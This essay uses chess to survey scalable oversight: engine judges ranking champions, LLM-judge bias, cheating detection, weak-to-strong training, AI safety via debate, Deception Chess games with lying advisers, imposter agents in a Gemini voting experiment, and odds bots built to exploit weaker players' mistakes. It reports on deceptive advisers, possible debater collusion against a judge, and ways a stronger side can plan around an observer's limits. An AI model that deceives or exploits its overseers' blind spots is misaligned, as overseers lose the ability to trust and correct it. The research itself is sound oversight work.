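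Guid and Bratko have a reasonable answer to the objection about search depth. The players who changed places in the ranking mostly had similar scores, as one would expect if they were about equally good.

To account for style, they had tried to measure how difficult each champion's positions were. Whenever a deeper search changed Crafty's best move, they added the gap between its evaluations of the best and second-best moves to the position's difficulty. Champions made larger errors in positions that this measure rated as harder, and Capablanca had faced unusually few of them. Guid then estimated how everyone would have scored with the same mix of positions. With Capablanca's mix, Kramnik overtook him, 0.099 to 0.101. With the mix faced by Mikhail Tal, a famous attacking player, Kramnik led Capablanca 0.109 to 0.118. Steinitz came last with both mixes.

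The correction fails when Crafty ranks the same wrong move first at every depth. The position then scores as easy, and a brilliant move there counts as an error in a simple position.

Guid also argued that a judge's bias is acceptable if it is the same for every player, and he found that Crafty's bias at each lower depth was about the same for all the champions. But he measured that bias against Crafty's own score at 12 plies, so this comparison would not reveal any unfairness that Crafty shows at every depth. Rybka 3 provides a better check, and after seeing its results, Guid and Bratko allowed that a program's style may affect the ranking, "but only to a limited extent".

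Guid and Bratko also discuss a much larger analysis by Charles Sullivan, who spent 15 months running 617,446 positions from the champions' whole careers through an engine. His ranking differed somewhat from theirs. They consider the two not directly comparable, because Sullivan ranked players on their best ten years and gave the engine a fixed time for each position rather than a fixed depth.

Language-model judges have similar biases. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), five models took turns as judge on one benchmark, and three different models came first depending on which was judging. When Qwen was the judge, it tied for first place, although the panel as a whole ranked it last. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that most judges ranked stronger and weaker models correctly but accepted too many wrong answers. One large judge caught weak models' mistakes well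 but became too lenient as the models it graded grew stronger and more like itself. A judge can therefore rank models correctly and still accept the wrong answers that an overseer would most want it to reject.

More comparisons by the same judge won't expose the bias. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that, in a standard model of pairwise grading, the comparisons don't reveal how much of a judge's preference reflects quality and how much reflects bias. It proposes checking the judge against a few trusted labels, or designing the comparisons so that the bias can be estimated. Chess researchers can get trusted labels from a stronger engine, as Guid and Bratko did with Rybka 3. An observer without a stronger judge would have to rely on the games' results.

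### What an average can hide

A correct ranking may also be of little use if a single move is enough to cause harm. Keren (2026), in *On the Effect of Cheating in Chess*, measured how much a few moves can matter. Two copies of Stockfish, set to the same reduced strength, played each other, and a full-strength copy could replace a limited number of White's moves. In the simplest version, the full-strength copy compared the expected result of its own move with that of a typical weak move, and intervened when the difference passed a threshold. With only one intervention allowed, the best threshold was about a fifth of a point.

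| Moves replaced | Average score, well-chosen moments | Average score, random moments |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 0.57 |

Four well-chosen moves helped about as much as a 400-point rating lead, while four moves at random moments made little difference. Keren expects smaller gains in games between people, because people more often spoil a winning position, and suggests subtracting about 0.08 from the scores.

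In a game with 25 usable moves, replacing one move changes the rate of agreement with a judge by at most four percentage points. Chance moves that rate by about ten points from game to game, so an observer watching the average would not notice the replacement. To find the move that mattered, the observer would have to know how much it gained, which Keren's helper worked out with a full-strength engine.

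Tests for cheating at chess do use an engine of that strength. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo and co-author of the critical review, has developed one of the best-known. Regan (2026), in *Chess Research and Public Interests*, describes how it works. An engine first evaluates the legal moves in each position. The model then estimates how likely an honest player with the suspect's rating would be to choose each one. Apart from a small correction, the probability of move i is

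p_i = p₁ ^ exp( (δ_i / s)^c )

where p₁ is the probability of the engine's best move and δ_i is how much worse move i is. The numbers s and c come from the games of players with the same rating. A low s means that the player can distinguish small differences in value, and a high c means fewer large mistakes. If the best move has a probability of 0.5, for example, a move that is worse by exactly s has a probability of about 0.15.

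The sum of p₁ over all the positions is the expected number of engine matches for an honest player. The test measures how many standard deviations the suspect's actual number is above the expected number.

Unlike a plain count of matches, the model accounts for the kind of positions a player faced. At a 1979 tournament in Montreal, Karpov shared first place although he matched the engine on 49.9 percent of his moves, the lowest rate in the field of ten. Regan and colleagues calculated that he should have matched it on 51.1 percent, because his games were less clear-cut than usual, and by that standard his play was normal for a world champion.

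None of this shows that a weak judge is enough, because the judge is stronger than the players. Regan lists reference engines rated around 3,540, while world championship players are rated about 2,800. The test catches people whose moves look too much like an engine's by comparing them with an engine of that class. Even with such a strong engine, Karpov's 18 games in Montreal are only enough to estimate his level of play to within 155 rating points either way. Regan and colleagues thought that such statistics could alert officials during an event but could not provide decisive evidence in court, since an honest player having the best tournament of their life also produces an improbable result.

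### Training a stronger player on a weaker one's answers

A weak judge might also be a useful teacher. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) asked whether a strong language model trained on a weaker model's answers would copy that model's mistakes or outperform it. The OpenAI researchers used models from the GPT-4 family. In one of their three tests, the model had to give the best first move in chess puzzles from the website Lichess.

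They first trained a small model on correct solutions and had it answer new puzzles. They then trained a larger model on those answers, mistakes included. For comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct solutions. The measure of success was the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct solutions − teacher's accuracy)

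A value of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and 1 means the teacher's mistakes did not harm the student's performance. On chess puzzles, students of the weakest teachers recovered almost nothing, but the share could exceed 40 percent when student and teacher were close in size. For a given teacher, the share fell on chess puzzles as the student grew, whereas it rose on language tasks.

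The largest students recovered noticeably more when the weak model taught them through two intermediate sizes, with each model teaching the next larger one, than when it taught them directly. The same method brought only small gains on language tasks and none in training a model to predict which chatbot answers people prefer.

Here too, the students' mistakes were not independent of their teachers' mistakes. On all the tasks, including chess, students agreed with their teachers more often than they would have if they had copied only the correct answers. Burns and colleagues also warned that learning may have been easier for their students than it would be for future systems, because the students' original training data already contained examples of human-level performance. The students had no incentive to hide their abilities, and the researchers could check their answers against the puzzles'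 known solutions.

These results date from 2023, and later methods have improved on them. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a student while learning when to trust the weak teacher, and describes the outcome as near-lossless. Its tests include chess puzzles. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) groups existing theories of why a student can outperform its teacher into three kinds. The student may be able to represent more than the teacher, its training may penalise complicated solutions more heavily, or the training may stop before the student has absorbed all the teacher's errors.

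## The view that a weak player can choose well among stronger advisers

A weak player may recognise a good move when someone suggests it, even if they would never have found it themselves. If judging moves is easier than finding them, a weak player with strong advisers could play well above their own level. The player's task is harder than that of the programs that ranked the champions, because the player must choose before the result is known and some advisers may want the player to lose.

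A shortlist alone adds little search depth. With 35 legal moves in each position, a player who considers only three proposals has about a twelfth as many lines to check. But searching one ply deeper multiplies the work by 35, so the saving isn't enough for even one more ply. Most of the benefit has to come from the advisers' judgement, or from what they say about each other's proposals.

### One contested line in place of the whole tree

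In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed making the advisers compete. Two AI systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks as the winner the one that gave the most true and useful information. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example from Go. A weak player can't tell whether a move recommended by AlphaZero is any good. But a second copy of AlphaZero can play the best countermove, the first copy can answer it, and so on to the end of the game, when even a novice can count the score.

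The same method works on a small tree. In the invented chess position from the first section, suppose one adviser tells White to take the unguarded pawn and another calls this a mistake. The judge can only count material. The advisers play the line out, one choosing White's moves and the other Black's, and the stars mark their choices.

```
White's knight takes the pawn *
├─ Black makes a quiet move                 +1
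└─ Black attacks the knight *
   ├─ White makes a quiet move
   │  └─ Black takes the knight             −2
   └─ White exchanges bishops *
      ├─ Black makes a quiet move           +1
      └─ Black takes the knight *           −2
```

The judge looks at one final position out of four, counts −2, and leaves the pawn alone. One position is enough because, when both sides choose their best moves, the line they follow ends in a position with the minimax value of the whole tree. The saving grows quickly with depth, since the judge of a debate still looks at only one of the roughly 1.8 billion final positions in a full six-ply tree with 35 moves per position.

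In general, the first debater should win if

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

where q is the question, the x's are the debaters' statements in turn, and H is the judge's verdict. The first debater needs an opening statement that it can defend against every reply, as in the definition of a search trap. Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect debaters, a judge with modest computing power could settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. They offered this as an analogy, not a prediction about real systems.

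In the same tree, if the second adviser overlooks the attack on the knight and suggests a quiet move, the line ends at +1 and the judge wrongly takes the pawn. The debaters therefore have to be about equally strong, and Irving and colleagues suggested using two copies of one system. The copies also have to oppose each other, and *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) warns that advanced debaters might work together to deceive the judge.

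A judge who stops too early makes the same mistake, because the count is still +1 just after Black attacks the knight. Irving and colleagues would continue the debate until one side sees no way to change the judge's mind and resigns. A strict length limit brings back the horizon effect, since the bishop exchange can push the loss of the knight past the end of the debate. To address this, they would let a debater argue that the question can't be settled in the time allowed, and reward the debater if that proves right.

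Finally, the judge has to be able to tell which side is ahead at the end of a line of play or argument. Counting material or Go points is easy, but a judge of an ordinary argument may prefer the conclusion they already believed. Irving and colleagues left this question to experiment. In their own small test, the judge was a program that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4 percent of the time with random pixels and 88.9 percent when two debaters, one of them lying, chose the pixels. When the liar did not have to name a digit in advance, accuracy with the debaters fell to 74.4 percent.

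### Two games of Deception Chess

Yudkowsky suggested testing whether people could get useful help from expert human advisers when two out of three were lying. Someone writing as Zane organised two such games and described the first in *Deception Chess: Game #1* (2023). Zane did not want the advisers to settle disputes by playing whole games against each other, because nobody can test a plan for advanced AI on another world first. The player therefore had to judge lines of play that stopped well before the end of the game. Irving and colleagues' argument is designed to avoid the need for such judgements.

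| | Game 1 | Game 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player | Alex, rated roughly 800–900 | Max, a beginner |
| Advisers | Roughly 1500–1600 | About 1900 on Chess.com |
| Opponent | Komodo 12, listed at 1600 but probably 1200–1300 | Komodo 10, listed at 1400, also inflated |
| Time used | About 2.5 of 3 hours | Just over 2 of 3 hours |
| Result | Win | Loss |
| Player's view of the advisers | 70 percent sure that a liar was the honest one | Sure that one liar was lying |

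The ratings for game 1 are on the US Chess Federation's scale, which is stricter than Chess.com's.

Zane was the honest adviser in game 1, and Adam Yedidia and aphyer were the liars. Alex focused on judging the moves and made little effort to test the advisers. He treated agreement among all three as a strong signal and avoided anything that looked risky. He found evaluating moves much easier than generating them, and the advisers suggested many moves that he could see were good but would not have considered himself. If the rating estimates are right, he was about 400 points weaker than Komodo and had an expected score of about 0.09 without help, so his win is some evidence that the advice helped.

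The game is weaker evidence that Alex could tell good advice from bad. Aphyer had planned to be almost entirely honest at first and betray Alex later, but Komodo played so badly that the chance never came. At move 21, Zane wanted to put the queen on an active square, and aphyer invented a worry that it might get trapped there. Alex believed aphyer, and an engine later showed that the danger was real, so the lie had probably saved him from a serious mistake. At move 30, Zane proposed a pawn advance that led to a simple win, but Alex didn't trust it because it involved a sacrifice. Zane, the honest adviser, had now been wrong once and had looked dishonest once, which may be why Alex ended up trusting aphyer more.

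At move 22 of game 2, Max's knight could take a rook in the corner. Blake, one of the liars, told him to take it, but Conor, the honest adviser, insisted it was a horrible blunder. The group was running out of time, and Max took the rook immediately. White then captured his queen. Max had won five points and lost nine on Shannon's scale, which a two-ply search would have shown.

Max said afterwards that he was sure Blake had been lying, though he may have become sure only when he lost the queen. He had not realised there were two liars. Once he knew, he correctly named Henri as the other, with 90 percent confidence.

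So Alex chose well without finding the honest adviser, and Max identified the liars but still lost. A player can be good at choosing moves but bad at spotting liars, or the reverse, because a liar who is waiting for the right moment gives good advice until then, and knowing that one adviser is lying doesn't tell the player which of the other moves is good.

Two games are too few to estimate how often either outcome would happen. Nobody played comparison games in which Alex or Max had no advisers, or three honest ones. The advisers were club players, and the skill gap in game 1 was smaller than Zane wanted. Komodo was also a poor opponent for this test because, as a reader pointed out, chess programs like it don't set traps, so the dishonest advisers had to talk the player into an active mistake.

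Zane blamed the loss in game 2 mainly on a lack of time. Max also misunderstood chess notation and at least once played a different move from the one his advisers had suggested. Readers disagreed about whether this spoiled the test. One thought that a complete novice might lose even with three honest advisers. Another replied that an honest adviser should anticipate such confusion, because people who get help from AI systems will be confused too.

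### When the judge cannot follow the line

In game 2 the advisers could hardly discuss anything more than a move or two ahead with Max, so they argued from general strategic ideas. This made it harder for Conor to justify his suggestions. Richard Willis, a chess player, had the same problem when he wrote both sides of two debates for *AI debate: test yourself against chess 'AIs'* and invited readers to pick the truthful adviser.

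In the first debate, the truthful adviser recommended a queen move and the deceptive one an exchange of queens. The three readers who posted their choices, one with a US Chess Federation rating of 2100 and the others with Chess.com ratings of about 1900 and 1450, all chose the exchange. Willis admitted that the two moves were close in strength, so this was not a serious error. More importantly, the 1450 player said they had at first sided with the truthful adviser, who then defended the queen move with a line of more than fifteen plies. The player couldn't check the line, began to suspect a trick, and changed sides.

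In the second debate, readers could question both advisers. The truthful one recommended a quiet pawn move that an engine scored at +2, and the deceptive one recommended a more aggressive pawn move that the engine scored at −2. After several rounds of questions, the same player was about 75 percent confident in the deceptive adviser and chose the losing move.

The deceptive adviser had said that if Black captured a pawn in reply, White would win material by force. Asked about a different move, the truthful adviser had explained that a similar sequence wins material but leaves Black slightly better. The player never asked either adviser whether the same was true of the disputed move. Willis's rules also kept the advisers from answering each other, so the truthful one could not rebut the lie. Afterwards, even with an engine's help, the player could follow the line for 12 plies and still not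 see why Black was winning.

Willis concluded that he couldn't argue from basic principles alone, because chess positions depend on concrete lines and both sides could probably appeal to principles equally well. This is a serious problem for debate about deep plans, since if the truth depends on a line the judge can't follow, an honest adviser has to simplify, and a liar can offer a simplification that sounds just as good.

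Cui, Ling and Ng (2026), in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, measured how much of a strong player's plan can be conveyed in words, without deceptive advisers. They gave players puzzles with a description of what to do, then used Stockfish to estimate each player's chance of winning from the position reached. The language model o3 scored 0.622 without help, 0.611 with a list of relevant concepts such as "fork", and 0.813 with a description based on the engine's concrete lines. Perfect play would have scored 0.877.

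Thirty university students also benefited, but less. On a different set of puzzles, where perfect play would score 0.722, descriptions from a chess manual raised their average score from 0.437 to 0.531, and descriptions written by o3 raised it to 0.513. These scores allow for several replies by the opponent. When the opponent made only the engine's preferred reply, o3's descriptions raised the students' average from 0.452 to 0.604. An honest explanation can therefore teach the main line and still leave the weaker player unprepared for other replies.

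AI advisers may also struggle to give the real reason for a good move. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) tested whether language models' explanations of an engine's choice also held in continuations the models hadn't seen. Fable 5 scored 3.1 percent when asked directly and 29.6 percent with a method that supplied reusable chess ideas. A judge who hears a fluent but shallow explanation learns little about whether the adviser's move is sound.

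### Advisers of unknown loyalty

*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposes replacing the human advisers with machines much stronger than the player. Each player gets one adviser, or oracle, designed to make the player either win or lose. The player knows the probability of each kind but not which kind it has. Always following the advice would be worse than always ignoring it, so the player has to be selective.

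They suggested training four AI systems together through self-play, as AlphaZero was: a player, a friendly oracle, a hostile oracle and an opponent. The opponent would learn separately so that it did not adapt to the oracles. The player would choose a move before hearing the oracles' advice and could then keep or change that move, which would show whether the advice had any influence. Once the oracles were trained, people could take the player's place.

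The main thing to measure would be how likely the oracle must be to be friendly before a player should listen. For a single piece of advice, suppose that following a friendly oracle gains G compared with ignoring it, and following a hostile one loses L. A player who can't evaluate the advice at all should follow it if the probability p that the oracle is friendly satisfies

p > L / (G + L)

Miller and colleagues give the example of a prize behind one of N doors. A blind guess succeeds one time in N, so the possible gain G is 1 − 1/N, the possible loss L is 1/N, and the player should listen whenever the probability p that the adviser is honest is above 1/N. A chess player in a hopeless position has almost nothing to lose and should listen to nearly anyone. In a good position, L is large, so the player needs to trust the adviser much more before listening. With one honest adviser in three,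 as in Deception Chess, following one at random is worthwhile only if the possible gain is more than twice the possible loss.

Past advice helps the player judge an oracle only if a hostile oracle would not have given it. If the player opens two doors in turn, and one hides a great prize and another a small one, a friendly oracle can prove itself by pointing to the great prize first, because a hostile oracle would never give that away. Game theorists call this a separating equilibrium because the two types behave differently. If there is also a trap that works only on the second door and harms the player more than the great prize helps, a hostile oracle will give up the great prize to gain trust. Both types then give the same first advice, and the player learns nothing about which type is advising. Aphyer tried to gain trust this way in game 1. A friendly oracle's best moves may also look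 too strange for the player to accept, as Zane's pawn advance did.

Nobody seems to have trained the full set of oracles yet. The maze game in *The Point of No Return* (2026) has a similar design, in which a guide who sees the whole maze advises an explorer who sees only nearby squares and may challenge the advice. *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) describes a larger chess experiment with four copies of the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro. On each turn, Stockfish offered four moves of varying quality, and the copies discussed them and voted. In some games, one copy was an imposter trying to get a weak move chosen. The opponent was Stockfish at a strength of 2200.

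| Setting (20 games each) | Median final score, in pawns |
|---|---|
| One agent alone | 0 |
| Four honest agents | +1.98 |
| Four honest agents, warned of a possible imposter | +0.47 |
| Strongest imposter, no warning | −2.85 |
| Strongest imposter, agents warned | +1.45 |
| Strongest imposter, outside detector removes suspects | +2.62 |

The imposter made the group choose the best move only slightly less often, on 61.5 percent of turns instead of 69.1 percent, but this turned a clear advantage into a lost position. Keren found the reverse effect, with a few good moves at the right moments winning games.

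A warning helped the agents choose better, even though the same model, acting as a judge, missed 61 percent of imposters. As with Alex, good choices did not require reliable detection. But the warning also hurt groups without an imposter, because honest agents began to accuse each other and sometimes themselves. The outside detector, which was trained on labelled examples of weaker imposters, did best. The experiment shows how a group copes with a dishonest peer, but because all four agents were equally capable, it does not show whether a weak player can cope with a stronger adviser.

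### Debates between language models

Experiments outside chess give a better idea of when debate helps a weaker judge. Kenton, Goodman and Shah (2024) found in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that debate led to better judgements than a single adviser arguing for an assigned answer. Debate also led to better judgements than the judge answering alone when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see, but the results were mixed when everyone had the same information. Chess is closer to the second case, since the judge sees the whole board and lacks only the ability to look as far ahead.

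Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used programming and logic problems where the judge could see everything. One model proposed a solution, another criticised it, and a weaker model decided whether it was correct. In three of five pairings, adding the critic raised the judge's score by about 14 to 16 points under the main prompt. In the other two it made no difference. The critic helped only if it recognised wrong answers better than the judge did and the judge checked its objections instead of just summarising them. In the small chess tree, the critic has to find the attack on the knight and the judge has to count the pieces afterwards.

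Further rounds of argument added nothing in that experiment. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), however, one more rebuttal nearly made up for deliberately weakening the judge. But *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites an earlier suggestion that debate helps only judges above some minimum ability.

People also seem to benefit from debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two claims about unfamiliar technologies, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while a single adviser did not improve it. Accuracy started below chance partly because about half the judges began with a false belief about the topic. After the debate, it was only a little better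 than chance, and judges were still wrong about two times in five.

Judges who don't expect deception may do worse. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people relied heavily on AI advice from the first trial, 83 percent of the time in one experiment, and cut back only after feedback showed the advice was bad. A chess player who follows a bad plan gets that feedback when they start losing pieces.

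## When the stronger side plans around the observer's limits: chess at material odds

In most of the games so far, the stronger side was just playing well. The observer may have a harder task if the stronger side picks moves that this observer will misjudge. Game theorists call this exploitation, which means choosing moves for their effect on a fallible opponent, at the risk of doing worse against a perfect one. It is easiest to see in odds games, where the stronger side starts with pieces missing, because an engine that is a queen down can't win unless its opponent makes mistakes.

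### Why ordinary engines rarely set traps

An ordinary engine uses minimax search, which assumes that the opponent will find any refutation the engine can find. In an invented example, the engine can keep a position level or offer a pawn as bait. If the opponent responds badly, the engine wins a rook (+5), but the right response leaves the engine a pawn down (−1). Minimax scores the bait at −1, so the engine keeps the position level, even against someone who would fall for the trap nine times in ten.

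If the engine had an estimate q of the chance that the opponent goes wrong, it would value the bait at

5q − (1 − q) = 6q − 1

and would offer the pawn whenever q was above one-sixth. Against a perfect player, it would lose the pawn for nothing. An ordinary engine may still play a move that contains a trap, but only when it thinks the move is at least as good as any other if the opponent sees through it.

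Most designers of superhuman game programs have chosen to ignore the opponent's weaknesses. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) describes one such program, Obscuro, which plays a chess variant where each side sees only part of the board. In one game, Obscuro gambled on a tactic that would win at once at least half the time and otherwise leave it three points down. That was probably the best move against a perfect opponent, but a slower endgame might have been safer against a much weaker one. Exploiting a weaker opponent therefore doesn't always mean setting traps.

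The Lichess article *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* compares the choice of whether to exploit an opponent's weaknesses to rock-paper-scissors. Nobody can exploit a player who chooses at random, but that player gains nothing from an opponent who always picks rock. Playing paper every time wins until the opponent switches to scissors. In the article's example, Leela, Stockfish's opponent in the 2020 match, was playing Black in an odds game and retreated a knight to avoid an exchange. An opponent as strong as Leela would probably have punished the retreat, but people often don't.

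### A search that freezes the opponent's mistakes

Leela's developers run several bots on Lichess that play with pieces missing. The early versions played better as they searched more positions, but only up to a point, after which they played worse. They therefore had to stop at about 800 positions per move when a queen down, 10,000 when a rook down and 20,000 when a knight down. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, set out to fix this weakness.

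These versions used AlphaZero's variant of the Monte Carlo tree search formula:

Q(s, a) + C P(s, a) √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

The new term, P, is the probability that the neural network gives the move before any search. As in the basic method, the visits gradually concentrate on the move that works best for the side to move. At the opponent's turns, they concentrate on the refutation once the search has found it.

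Joshi changed only what happens at the opponent's turns:

1. At its own turns, the program uses the formula throughout.
2. At the opponent's turns, it uses the formula until the position has had a fixed number of visits.
3. It then freezes the share of visits that each reply has received. On every later visit, it picks a reply at random in those proportions, however well or badly the replies turn out.

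If the limit is n visits and a reply has received n(a) of them, its probability from then on is n(a)/n. With an infinite limit, the method is the same as the ordinary search.

For example, suppose the limit is ten visits and the opponent has three replies to a trap. The natural reply has had seven visits and is worth +0.8 to the engine, on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Another has had two visits and is worth 0. The refutation has had one visit and is worth −0.6. With the frozen proportions, the trap is worth

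0.7 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0 − 0.1 × 0.6 = +0.50

In an ordinary search, the refutation would receive more and more of the visits, and the value would fall towards −0.6.

Joshi tested both methods a queen down against a fixed opponent:

| Positions searched per move | Wins, ordinary search | Wins, search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.4% | 36.8% |
| 800 | 35.3% | 57.8% |
| 20,000 | 25.4% | 81.7% |

In the ordinary method, more search improves both the engine's own moves and the replies it predicts. A side that is a queen down loses against best play, so an engine that assumes best play has little basis for choosing a difficult position over a simple one. By 20,000 positions, this drawback outweighed the benefit of the engine's better moves. Search-contempt keeps the benefit because the engine searches deeper for its own moves while the opponent it models stays as weak as before.

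Joshi does not identify the opponent or say how many games the percentages are based on. However, the bots also gained about 150 Elo points against people on Lichess after switching to the method, enough to raise the expected score against a previously equal opponent from 50 to about 70 percent.

The method favors a move more strongly the more its value differs between a short search and a long one. Joshi suggests that it could therefore generate chess puzzles automatically. It is also close to a procedure for finding moves that a shallower observer will misjudge.

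The risk is that the opponent sees more than the engine's search assumes. In one self-play game with the limit set to five visits, White advanced a pawn in a level position instead of playing the best move. The network scored the new position at 0.004, almost level, but the position's true value was −0.82, close to a certain loss. One move later, the network's score had fallen to −0.34.

The frozen replies would predict human mistakes poorly if the network had learned nothing about how people play. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), which introduced the move-predicting network Maia, found that an engine with reduced search depth does not predict human moves well. Leela's developers therefore trained the network on games against opponents that imitate people, as Leela Chess Zero's *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (2024) describes.

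Kolby Mcgowan, one of the developers, described the training in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, a forum thread started by the grandmaster Larry Kaufman. In the training games, a Leela network plays one colour with a piece missing, and a human-like network always plays the other. The network trained on these games learns odds play for one side and human play for the other, so its search can look for moves that people are likely to miss.

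Mcgowan added that the developers had since changed the search because the very low visit limit had caused blunders. The program now spends part of its effort on an ordinary search and the rest on the frozen replies. With enough searching, it still "refutes itself" and stops trying tricks. The steady improvement in Joshi's table may therefore not hold for the version people now play.

The bots plan around the mistakes of a typical strong player, not those of their actual opponent. They don't study an opponent's earlier games, although in principle they could. The evidence from these bots is therefore about a stronger player that has a rough model of human mistakes, and one with a good model of a particular observer might do better still.

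### From Stockfish without a queen to Leela without one

*When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, a 2023 post by the blogger titotal, reported how much extra material an ordinary player needed to beat Stockfish. Titotal put his own strength at about 1100 on the international scale. By the Elo formula, his chance of winning with equal pieces was one in 1.3 million.

| Missing from Stockfish | titotal's results |
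|---|---|
| Queen | Nine wins in ten games |
| Two bishops | Two wins in the four games he describes |
| Rook | First draw after about 20 losses, first win some 30 games later |
| Knight | Lost every time |

He concluded that a large enough advantage in resources will always overcome a difference in intelligence.

The Leela bots changed how large that advantage has to be. Leela Chess Zero's early announcement, *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*, put the bot's Lichess rating without a queen at about 1800 in rapid games (usually 10 to 15 minutes a side). titotal's Lichess rapid rating was 1600, so he could expect to score only about 24 percent against that bot, compared with roughly 90 percent against Stockfish. The comparison is rough, because he doesn't mention playing Stockfish against a clock. The early bots didn't yet have search-contempt or specially trained networks,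 only a setting that made Leela expect a weaker opponent.

*Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) reports that by December 2025 a person needed to be nearly as strong as an International Master to break even with the queen-odds bot at blitz, where each player has a few minutes for the whole game. People with enough extra material do beat the bots, so titotal's broader point still holds. But his figures for how much is enough apply only to an engine that didn't choose its moves to lead him into mistakes.

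Kaufman runs the bots on his home computers, and most of the match results come from him. In May 2025, Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, played 16 games against the knight-odds bot. Kaufman (2025), in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, reported that Nakamura won one, drew two and lost 13. That was better than the earlier results of players in the world's top 50, who had scored 4 percent in 80 games against the same version, without a win.

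Nakamura expected rook odds to make more of a difference than they did. In a match that summer, he won two games, drew five and lost seven, although he had White in eight of the 14 (Kaufman, 2025, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*).

In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to beat another bot over 30 consecutive blitz games. This bot gives up its queen for one of the opponent's knights. After 300 games it had scored over 86 percent against International Masters and a grandmaster, so Kaufman gave the players an extra second per move. Several more grandmasters tried and failed. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that the winner was Jeffery Xiong, who is rated over 2700 at blitz. He scored 20 to 14 in total, despite losing more games than he won on his first day.

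| Date | Human players | Missing from the bot | Minutes + seconds per move | Human result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Nakamura | Knight | 3 + 2 | 1 win, 2 draws, 13 losses |
| Mid-2025 | Nakamura | Rook | 3 + 2 | 2 wins, 5 draws, 7 losses |
| From February 2025 | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | Rook | Mostly 3 + 2 | 9 wins, 11 draws, 39 losses |
| November 2025 | 17 players rated 1900 to 2463 | Rook | 90 + 30 | 5 wins, 8 draws, 18 losses |
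| March 2026 | Xiong | Queen, for a knight | 3 + 1 | Won 20–14 |

The handicap is evidently too small to offset the difference in strength at blitz, but the bots' tricks don't account for all of that difference. Kaufman argued that the side with less material should avoid even trades against any opponent, because being behind by 9 to 8 is better than being behind by 5 to 4. He was disagreeing with a forum member who thought the bots' refusal to trade pieces worked only on people. In his tests against networks trained on human games, the odds bots did far better than normal engines. He thought their advantage was probably smaller against traditional engines, but still clear.

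### What the public games can show

The bots had played over a million games by December 2025. Gillen's *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* graphs one bot's results by handicap, player rating and time limit. The bot always moves quickly, so a longer limit gives extra time only to the human.

Gillen thought the data made the bot look too strong. People who start winning tend to stop or choose a harder handicap, while people who keep losing get curious and carry on. Players also copy the bot's pace and think less than they would against a person. One person with more than a thousand games produced a spike in one of the graphs. Gillen guessed that ratings estimated from the graphs were a couple of hundred points too high as a result. A reader suggested that people also resign too readily because the games are unrated and the bot will always accept a rematch.

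Candidate Master ArnieChipmunk's record shows how much this last bias can matter. In *How I Managed to Finally Beat LeelaKnightOdds With Black*, he describes playing almost a thousand games against the knight-odds bot and scoring barely 1 percent. But he resigned most of them in the first few moves because he hadn't got the opening he wanted, so those losses aren't evidence of whether he could recognise a plan.

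The organised matches avoid some of these problems. In the Jerusalem tournament, the players competed for prize money and had much more time, and most of them used a real board, but they still lost more games than they won.

### What helped people

Extra time helped the human players a great deal. Leela Chess Zero's developers calculated that the rook-odds bot performed at about 2909 at blitz and 2321 in the long games in Jerusalem. The two figures come from different opponents, but the gap of nearly 600 points is somewhat larger than the usual estimate of 500 for ordinary chess. At long time limits, the developers now expect the rook-odds bot to be evenly matched with someone rated about 2400, and the knight-odds bot with someone rated about 2600. The grandmaster Joel Benjamin won an eight-game match at knight odds in January 2025, though a forum thread, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight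 Odds Classical match*, describes it as close. The conditions in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) gave him an hour plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela moved almost instantly.

A few extra seconds can matter because the games are long. Beating the queen-for-knight bot took more than 70 moves on average. If a player made a serious mistake on 3 percent of moves (an invented figure), the chance of getting through 70 moves without one would be about 12 percent. Halving the mistake rate would raise that chance to about 35 percent.

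Trading pieces also helped. titotal started his queen-odds games with 39 points of material against 30, a lead of 30 percent. If both sides lose their bishops and knights, the count becomes 27 to 18, a lead of 50 percent. Trades also leave fewer threats to look for. If they reduced the number of legal moves per position from 35 to 10, a player who could examine 1.5 million final positions would see six plies ahead instead of four.

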